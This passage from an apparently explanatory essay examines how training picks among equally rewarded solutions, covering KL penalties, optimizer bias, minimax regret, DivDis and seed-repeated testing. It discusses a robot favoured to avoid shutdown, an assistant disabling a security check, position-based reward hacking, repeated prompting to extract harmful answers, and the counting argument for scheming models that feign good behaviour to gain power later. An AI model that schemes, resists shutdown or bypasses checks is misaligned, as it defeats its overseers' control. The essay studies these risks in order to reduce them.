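There is now only one optimal policy, so the weak and strong safety claims are equivalent. Both are false, because the robot takes the unsafe route as often as the safe one at every temperature. Raising the temperature reduces the danger only by making the robot worse at its job.

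The result also depends on how the designers divide up the options. Suppose the robot can drive through the cable at nine different speeds, and the designers list each speed as a separate action worth 10. At a temperature of 1, the robot takes route A only 10% of the time and cuts the cable 87% of the time, even though only the number of listed actions has changed.

Over several steps, the entropy reward can also favor staying switched on. Suppose shutting down is worth 10 and ends all further choices, while continuing leads to a choice among ten ways of working, each also worth 10. With no discounting, the entropy reward for that later choice adds τ log 10 to the value of continuing, or about 2.3 at a temperature of 1. The agent then continues ten times as often as it shuts down, although all eleven outcomes are worth the same under the original objective.

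### Staying close to a reference model

Developers who fine-tune a language model with rewards often penalize it for moving away from a reference model, usually the version they started from. The standard objective is

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for response y, and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference model's. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows, this penalty is equivalent to an entropy reward plus a term that favors whatever the reference model was likely to do. The best policy is

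π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. If two responses earn the same reward, the evidence doesn't favor either, so the prior decides between them.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) states that the odds between two equally rewarded responses stay exactly where the reference model had them, whatever the value of β. This is because dividing the formula for one response by the formula for the other cancels Z, and equal rewards make the exponentials cancel too. In a small test, a response that began 15 times as likely as an equally rewarded one was still 15 times as likely after training.

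Suppose a coding assistant can solve a task safely, solve it by switching off a security check, or fail. Both solutions earn 1 and failure earns 0. With β = 0.1, training has this effect:

| Response | Reward | Reference model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task safely | 1 | 45% | 90% |
| Solves it by switching off the check | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| Fails | 0 | 50% | 0.005% |

Training leaves the odds between the two solutions at 9 to 1. But the assistant switches off the security check twice as often as before, because the probability that used to go to failures is now split between the two solutions in the same ratio. A developer who tracked only the odds would miss this increase.

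The rewards also have to be exactly equal. If switching off the check earned β log 9 more, the odds would be even. That is 0.22 when β is 0.1, but only 0.0022 when β is 0.001, a setting that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. With a penalty that weak, an advantage of 0.1 would multiply the odds of switching off the check by about 10⁴³, so the reference model's preference for safety would make no practical difference.

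The formula also requires that the penalty be positive, that the reference model stay fixed and give both responses some probability, and that the network be able to represent the best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the network can't represent it, a weak penalty pushes training toward whichever reachable policy gives the most correct answers, even if that policy has lost most of the reference model's variety.

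### When training stops early

The formula also describes only the end of training, and developers usually stop before then. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens along the way in a simplified model without a penalty. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of two responses, and a₁ and a₂ are the amounts by which their rewards exceed the current average, then

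d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

When the rewards are equal, a₁ and a₂ are equal too. If both are positive, the more likely response becomes even more likely relative to the other, because the model produces it more often and so training reinforces it more.

Under this equation, the coding assistant's odds in favor of the safe solution rise from 9 to 1 to about 80 to 1 by the time failures have fallen to 1%. If the reference model had instead favored switching off the check by 9 to 1, the odds would have risen to about 80 to 1 in favor of that unsafe solution.

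Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which seems too strong when rewards are equal. As failures disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of both solutions approaches zero, so the drift slows. If every possible response earned the same reward, there would be no drift in this model. In their experiments, though, the drift was strong enough that a standard training method put most of its probability on one of four equally good regions of a grid, even with an entropy reward.

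Adding the penalty doesn't prevent the early drift. At the start the model is identical to its reference, so a small move away from it incurs almost no penalty. The odds first move away from 9 to 1 and return only as training approaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its reference. A developer who stops training early can't assume that the model still has the reference model's odds.

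Real training also involves luck, because the model learns from a random sample of its own answers. Feng and colleagues resumed training from the same half-trained Countdown model ten times, changing only the later sampling. The finished models admitted from 11% to 88% of their failures, depending on the run. This was the widest range in eight such tests, and the typical range was much smaller.

Applying a reference penalty to the model's properly formatted but wrong answers made its rate of admitting failure depend less on luck. The standard deviation across 20 training runs fell from 19 percentage points to 9, while the average stayed about the same. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since the penalty pulls behavior that the reward ignores back toward the reference model. The models also solved somewhat fewer puzzles with the penalty.

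### The optimizer's path or the size of the target

A network trained from random weights has no reference model whose sensible behavior it can preserve. Many networks may fit its training data equally well, and researchers disagree about what determines which one training produces. Some think the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is biased toward certain solutions. Others think some solutions fill more of the space of possible weights, so almost any search would find them.

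A model with two weights shows how an optimizer can determine which of several equally good solutions a model learns. Suppose the model predicts whether the warehouse robot should avoid an object by adding one weight if the object is a cable and another if it is red. Every training cable is red and should score 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard optimizer, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Starting from zero, it raises both equally and stops at 0.5 each. A grey cable then scores 0.5, because only the cable weight applies.

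If the camera reports redness as 3 instead of 1, gradient descent stops at a weight of 0.1 for cables and 0.3 for redness, because the stronger signal gets the larger change. A grey cable now scores only 0.1. If training instead starts with weights of 1 for cables and 0 for redness, the model already fits the data and never changes, so a grey cable scores 1. In each case gradient descent reaches the solution nearest its starting point, which is a proven property of linear models.

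The first evidence for the other view comes from untrained networks. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights ten billion times for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. Some functions came up again and again, and these tended to be simple. If all 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions that the network could in principle compute were equally likely, even one repeat would be almost impossible.

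In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard and colleagues (2021) tested whether training follows the same odds. They trained image classifiers many times, typically on 10,000 images, and recorded how each one labeled 100 test images. They then compared how often training produced each set of labels with an estimate of how often random weights that fit the training data would produce it. The two frequencies agreed closely over many orders of magnitude.

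Huang and colleagues (2020) estimated the volumes directly in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. On a set of house-number photos, the regions around solutions that did well on new images were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around solutions that did badly. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) replaced the optimizer with random guessing, drawing weights until a network labeled every training example correctly. Guessing is practical only with very few training examples, but in that case these networks did about as well on new images as networks trained normally.

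Other experiments show that the optimizer still matters. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) compared guessed and trained networks of different sizes. Wider networks did better on new images when trained by gradient descent but not when guessed, so that improvement came from the optimizer. Deeper networks did worse either way, which suggests that the architecture was the cause.

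The starting point of training also matters. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2020), Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas trained networks first on randomly assigned labels and then on the correct ones. Without explicit measures to keep them simple, the networks fit the correct labels perfectly but did badly on new images. The first stage changed the outcome, so volume alone does not decide it.

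Volume seems to explain why training so rarely finds absurd solutions, while the optimizer and the starting point influence which of the reasonable ones it finds. Volume may not settle the ties that matter for safety. For example, a planner that avoids cables and one that avoids red things are both simple, and neither obviously has the larger volume. Mingard and colleagues also found smaller differences that depended on the optimizer's settings, and these could be enough to settle such a tie.

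Most of this evidence also concerns small image classifiers. Fehlauer and colleagues found that language models trained with different seeds became less alike between about steps 256 and 2,000, even though every model was getting better at predicting text. For rare words, the models ended up less alike than they were before training.

### The counting argument for scheming

The same dispute underlies a well-known argument about dangerous AI. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether training might produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. A schemer and an honest model could earn the same reward, in which case they would be tied in training.

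A strict version of the counting argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, such as wanting what its designers rewarded.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will seek a high reward as a means to that goal.
3. So there are more kinds of schemer that earn a high reward than kinds of non-schemer.
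4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to select a schemer.

The second premise assumes that scheming works. A schemer would have less reason to behave well if, for example, training would change its goals anyway. The step from the third premise to the conclusion assumes that training is more likely to find types of model that have more versions.

Carlsmith prefers a looser argument that doesn't rely on that last step. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn a high reward, so scheming deserves serious weight unless there is a specific reason to think training avoids them. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models capable of it.

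Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the strict argument would also wrongly predict that training nearly always produces a network that has merely memorized its training data. Such networks outnumber those that do well on new data, because they can do anything on other inputs, while a network that does well on new data has to compute a fairly specific function.

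They also object to counting goals at all, because the count depends on how we divide them up, just as the robot's choice depended on whether its designers listed one way of cutting the cable or nine. They also doubt that a network has a separate part that stores its goal and could store any goal. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger answered that their comparison should count the settings of a network's weights, or the programs that could produce the behavior, instead of the behaviors. Suppose every program is 120 bits long, but some ignore their final bits. A solution that needs 100 bits leaves 20 free, so 2²⁰ programs implement it. One that needs 110 bits has only 2¹⁰, which is 1,024 times fewer. Memorizing the data takes many more bits than finding the pattern in it, so counting programs correctly predicts that training won't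 favor memorizers.

This keeps counting usable as a method but removes much of the support for the strict argument. If a particular schemer needed ten more bits than an honest model, it would take 1,024 schemers of that length, each with a different goal, to fill the same space as the honest model. Each further bit would double the number required. The result therefore depends on whether the variety of possible goals outweighs whatever extra machinery scheming needs.

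Carlsmith's report gives reasons why training might or might not favor a schemer. A schemer's goal can be almost anything, so it could be a very simple one, whereas the goal that designers intend may take more bits to specify. But a schemer also has to work out that behaving well serves its goal, and training might put that computation to better use. Carlsmith doesn't regard either effect as clearly decisive.

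None of the volume experiments measured networks that could scheme, so they don't show which group would fill more space. They do support Belrose and Pope's point that the number of distinct behaviors is a poor guide to what training finds. But they don't justify a figure as low as 0.1%. Good performance on new images shows that training avoids memorizers, but it can't rule out schemers, which would also perform well on new examples. Carlsmith's looser argument is still a reason to take scheming seriously, though it gives little help in choosing a number.

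## Steering which solution training finds

If designers do nothing, the optimizer or luck settles a training tie. They can instead change the data or the objective so that the wrong solution scores worse, train several different solutions and select one, or test whatever model training produces.

### Training on the worst levels

The two route planners in the warehouse tied because every cable in their maps was red. A few maps with grey cables would give them different scores, but if such maps are very rare, they barely change the average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for agents that train on many versions of a task, called levels.

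The main example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that only wants to reach the corner usually gets the cheese too. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does badly at the right one. In the maze, the distinguishing levels are mostly those with the cheese somewhere else.

Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest average reward. Suppose 0.1% of training levels are distinguishing, and a policy that sends the mouse to the corner loses the full reward of 1 in each of them. Its average loss in training is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can stop at this policy. If 90% of levels after release are distinguishing, the same policy loses 0.9 on average.

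A policy's regret in a level is the best reward any policy could earn there minus the reward this policy earns. The goal of minimax regret training is to minimize a policy's largest regret across all levels, so it doesn't matter how rare the worst level is.

| Policy | Average loss in training | Largest regret in any level |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.001 | 1 |
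| Most that training tolerates | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The corner policy passes the first test and fails the second by a factor of 100.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance, some policy within that tolerance of the best average pursues the wrong goal everywhere. Training that maximizes the average could therefore end at such a policy, though the theorem doesn't show that it will. They also prove that under minimax regret, every policy within the tolerance stays within it after release, whatever the new mix of levels.

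The proof of the second theorem relies on the agent being able to see which level it is in. A single policy can therefore be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret over any mix of levels is also at most ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy whose average regret is at most ε for every mix of levels is within ε of the minimax regret optimum.

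Designers need strong claims like this one, which allow for imperfect training. Adding distinguishing levels to ordinary training gives less protection. If those levels make up 2% of training and the tolerance is still 0.01, a mouse could pass while ignoring the cheese in half of them, though not in all of them.

### What the guarantee assumes

Designers need a space of levels that includes some that would reveal a wrong goal, and a reward that is correct in those levels. They don't need to know which levels those are or what the wrong goal is. The agent has to see everything relevant about its level. Training also needs a way to find the levels with the highest regret, usually a program called the adversary. If the adversary finds levels with slightly less than the maximum regret, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

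The guarantee covers only what the reward measures. Routes A and B both have zero regret in every warehouse, because the robot's objective omits the off switch. Minimax regret can therefore break a tie that exists only in the training environments, but not an exact tie in the objective.

It also can't help when no available level separates the goals. According to a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a language model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to choose by position, even though every training example was factually and logically correct. An adversary could expose this only if it could reorder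 the options.

Training on the levels where the agent earns least fails badly, because the lowest rewards come from mazes where walls cut off the cheese and no policy can do well. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it, about 80% of the adversary's levels were unsolvable for most training mixes, and the agents didn't learn to handle even ordinary mazes. Selecting levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in an impossible level.

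### Results in three mazes

The researchers tested minimax regret in three small maze games. In the first, the test placed the cheese away from the corner. In the second, cheese and a dish shared a square during most of training but were apart in the test. In the third, the mouse earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys would waste time collecting extra ones.

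They compared three ways of choosing levels. Domain randomization draws them from a fixed mix. PLR keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trains on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes small edits to the levels it keeps.

Domain randomization produced the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough. Every regret-based method worked at 1% in the corner game, and some worked at lower shares. The best combination, ACCEL with exact regret calculations, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

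Those exact calculations relied on a program that computed the best possible score for each maze. Designers won't have such a program for most real tasks. A more practical estimate compares the agent's latest score with the best score it has achieved in that level. In the key game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely scores well there by chance, and the estimate understates how much better it could do.

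Other failures came from the search for levels. When the training mix had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese. Some agents that usually found the cheese also did badly when it was on particular squares.

The regret-based methods took about twice as long per run, roughly 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two simpler games. Spending extra time on ordinary training was less effective. In the dish game, when distinguishing levels were very rare, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did worse than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

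These results are good evidence that the method helps, but the theorem applies only to policies that nearly solve the minimax problem, and current methods don't always find such a policy. The mazes are also tiny, and finding the worst situation for a general-purpose assistant would be much harder than finding the worst place for the cheese in a maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will also be better adversaries.

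### Minimax regret can leave ties of its own

If the agent can't see everything about its level, some regret may be unavoidable, and then many policies can have the same worst-case regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, note that chance and the network's starting weights typically determine which of these policies training finds.

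One test has 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see which one, and gets a reward of 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. In the rest it has to guess, and gets 10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. The best it can do there is guess at random, which gets about −9.7 on average. Its regret is the gap between that and the 10 it would get if it knew the answer, or about 19.7. In a level with a visible answer, its regret is at most 2. An agent that guesses at random when the answer is hidden therefore has the same worst-case regret whether it gets every visible answer right or every one wrong.

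The choice of training levels makes this worse. The adversary keeps picking the guessing levels because their regret is highest, even though the agent has nothing left to learn from them. In the experiment, ordinary regret-based training almost never included the visible answers, and the agent failed to use them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for this by adding a term to their guarantee, equal to the unavoidable regret in the worst levels minus the unavoidable regret after release. If every answer were visible after release, the term would be 19.7, and the guarantee would be useless because the agent can lose only 2.

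Beukman and colleagues instead rank the levels, as designers can rank goals. They first minimize the worst regret and fix the agent's behavior in every situation those worst levels can produce. Then they minimize the worst regret in the remaining levels, and repeat. The resulting agent solved every lever level with a visible answer and did no worse when it had to guess. For four simulated robots that had to walk forward, average scores ranged from −50 to 126 without this refinement and from 193 to 344 with it.

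Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain unavoidable regret, which hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. It seems more likely in real use, where an agent often can't tell what its users want. The refinement also requires knowing which situations each set of levels could produce. This is easy to compute for levers but may be impractical elsewhere.

### Training models that disagree

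Designers can also keep the ambiguous data, train several models that fit it in different ways, and then choose one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced such a method, called DivDis. The paper illustrates it with training photos in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could recognize the animal and another the background, and both would be perfectly accurate on these photos. The correct label for a single photo of a cow in the desert would show which classifier to use.

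DivDis trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads, which all learn to label the training photos correctly. The heads also make predictions on unlabeled photos from the setting where designers will use the model, and the method penalizes each pair of heads if one's predictions carry information about the other's. It penalizes shared information instead of rewarding disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another on the new photos would disagree with it completely while still using the same feature.

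To choose a head, a person labels a few of the photos on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the most accurate head.

One experiment used pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training pictures, every waterbird was over water and every landbird was over land. The unlabeled pictures also included waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. This table gives each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. The methods that used selection had 16 labels.

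| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | 34.8% |
| Two ordinary networks, then selection | 36.0% |
| DivDis with two heads, then selection | 82.4% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary networks did worse than chance on some birds, presumably because they relied on the background. Choosing between the two networks hardly helped because neither was a good option. Training with different seeds doesn't guarantee different solutions, just as the reward models in an ensemble can share the same errors.

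### What the extra information must contain

The labels have to cover cases where the candidate solutions disagree. No number of extra photos of waterbirds over water would help. For the route planners, a map with a grey cable would help, and so would one with a red hose that the robot can safely drive over.

Choosing examples at random can easily miss such cases. If the heads disagree on 1% of the new photos, a random sample of 16 will contain no disagreement 85% of the time. Picking the photos with the most disagreement solves this, and in one simple image task, labeling a single photo chosen this way was enough. But the label has to be correct, and the unlabeled photos have to include a revealing case.

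A person can instead look at which part of a picture each head relies on. This may need no new labels, but the person still has to know which part should matter.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) make models differ in another way, by training each to be sensitive to different changes in its input. They keep those changes close to ones that occur in natural images, because models could otherwise differ only in how they react to meaningless noise. In one test, three models gave the same answers to most questions about photos while relying on different visual clues. Teney and colleagues stress that designers can't tell from scores on familiar data which such model will do best on other data, so they always need another basis for choosing.

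This is a serious limitation for safety. A person can label a photo of a cow in the desert at a glance, but two language models might behave differently only when a task is too difficult for people to check, or when a model concludes that nobody is watching. To choose between them, designers would need examples of exactly those situations and a reliable judgment of which behavior was right.

### When the right solution isn't among the candidates

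Selecting the best candidate doesn't help if all the candidates are wrong. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, assuming that someone always picks the best candidate. Even so, the results depended heavily on the unlabeled data. DivDis worked best when the misleading feature gave the right answer for half of the unlabeled examples. D-BAT, which trains each new model to disagree with the earlier ones, worked best when that feature was always wrong. Away from these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Designers who haven't identified the misleading feature would have trouble knowing how often it is right.

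The type of network mattered too. Switching from the best pretrained network to the second best lowered the score by up to 20 points. In another test, a simple network scored 89% with one set of unlabeled images, and a more complex one scored 57%. With a different set, the simple network scored 55% and the more complex one 77%. The training images were the same throughout, and guessing would have scored 50%.

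Training more candidates didn't solve the problem. On the bird pictures, with the second-best network, DivDis's worst-group accuracy was 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. This may be because twenty yes-or-no examples have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers, so a handful of candidates can easily miss the right one. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n unlabeled examples, there can be 2n − 1 models that all fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half of those examples, and do no better than guessing. With 100 unlabeled examples, there could be 199 such models.

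These methods therefore still depend on training to favor sensible solutions. This often helps DivDis, because the right solution tends to be among the first few that training finds after the most obvious one. But Lee and colleagues also tested it on pictures made of four smaller images, each of which predicted the training label. With four heads, the best head for each image scored 99.4%, 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4%. If the last image had been the one that mattered, none of the heads would have been much use.

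### What it means if 59 runs pass

Designers who can't list the possible solutions can still train with several seeds and test each model. The earlier limits for 3 and 59 runs come from setting the chance that all n runs pass, (1 − q)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for the failure rate q:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all passing | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
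| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One failure changes the calculation considerably. Designers would need 93 runs with no more than one failure to keep the upper limit at 5%.

The runs have to be independent examples of the procedure being tested. If a company fine-tunes one pretrained model with 59 seeds, the result applies only to fine-tuning that model. It can't show how often a new pretraining run would go wrong, and the study by Chang and colleagues suggests that pretraining runs matter more for which jailbreaks succeed.

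The test also has to detect the failure. If it detects an unsafe model only half the time, 59 passes are compatible with almost 10% of runs being unsafe. If it never covers the relevant behavior, the passes are no evidence about that behavior. For example, the CoinRun agents would have passed any number of tests with the coin at the right-hand end.

Repeated runs therefore measure how reliable a training procedure is on a particular test. They can't replace testing the model a company releases, because up to 5% of further runs could still fail.

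### Testing the model that people will use

Even a single trained model may answer the same prompt differently each time, because the software usually picks words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging prompts by a single answer misclassified 7.6% of them. At a temperature of 1, a setting that allows considerable randomness, refusals changed between attempts on 19.4% of prompts, compared with 7.8% at a temperature of 0.

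An attacker can exploit this by repeating the prompt. Among cases where a model complied with a harmful prompt at least once, the median number of attempts needed to get a harmful answer was two, and 69% of the prompts were expected to succeed within five. If a model complies with a prompt 20% of the time, a single test will miss this 80% of the time, and ten independent tests will all miss it 11% of the time.

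The formula for runs also works for prompts. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real use all get safe answers, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. At a million requests a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 failures a day. The estimate doesn't apply to attackers, who choose prompts they expect to cause failures.

Comparing two training methods is harder than testing one model, because each method's score also varies between seeds. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulate such comparisons for medical imaging, adding the variance between seeds to the uncertainty from the choice of test images. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. Even with an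 unlimited test set, one method would have to lead by about 2.3 points for us to be 95% confident that it was better. With five runs of each method, the required lead would fall to about 1 point.

Sanchez and colleagues estimated the variation between seeds from small data sets and expect it to be lower on large ones.

### How much repetition developers can afford

Some developers of small models now routinely repeat their training runs with different seeds. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million parameters. Three seeds of one recipe scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness, a spread almost as wide as that of the last fourteen checkpoints across all recipes, which had ranged from 75 to 82. The same three seeds failed 46, 30 and 59 times on a release test called the identity gate. The project adopted three seeds per round and stopped treating one-point differences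 as meaningful.

Its records also show that better data can help more than extra seeds. Adding a missing kind of example raised the number of agent requests the model correctly refused from 34 of 64 to all 64, and the improvement held in later seeds. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test used the same request template as the safety training data. Even so, choosing the best of several seeds wouldn't have supplied the missing examples.

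Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose Greek reasoning model was much larger, found that changing the seed affected accuracy more than any change they made to the data or recipe. They recommend repeating a run before comparing recipes, which took them one additional fine-tuning run. Two runs are enough to reveal a large difference, but they give very little evidence about a failure that occurs in one run out of twenty.

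Public collections of repeated pretraining runs, such as PolyPythias and DataDecide, contain small models, and the processor time needed for 59 runs grows steeply with model size. Leading laboratories do not appear to publish repeated pretraining runs of their largest models, so outsiders can't tell how much the safety of those models varies from run to run.

A laboratory that can afford only one such run would probably do better to spend the extra money on finding situations where good and bad solutions behave differently. It can add some of these to the training data and use others to test the model it releases. The test cases have to stay out of training, because otherwise a pass may show only that the model has learned those particular cases.
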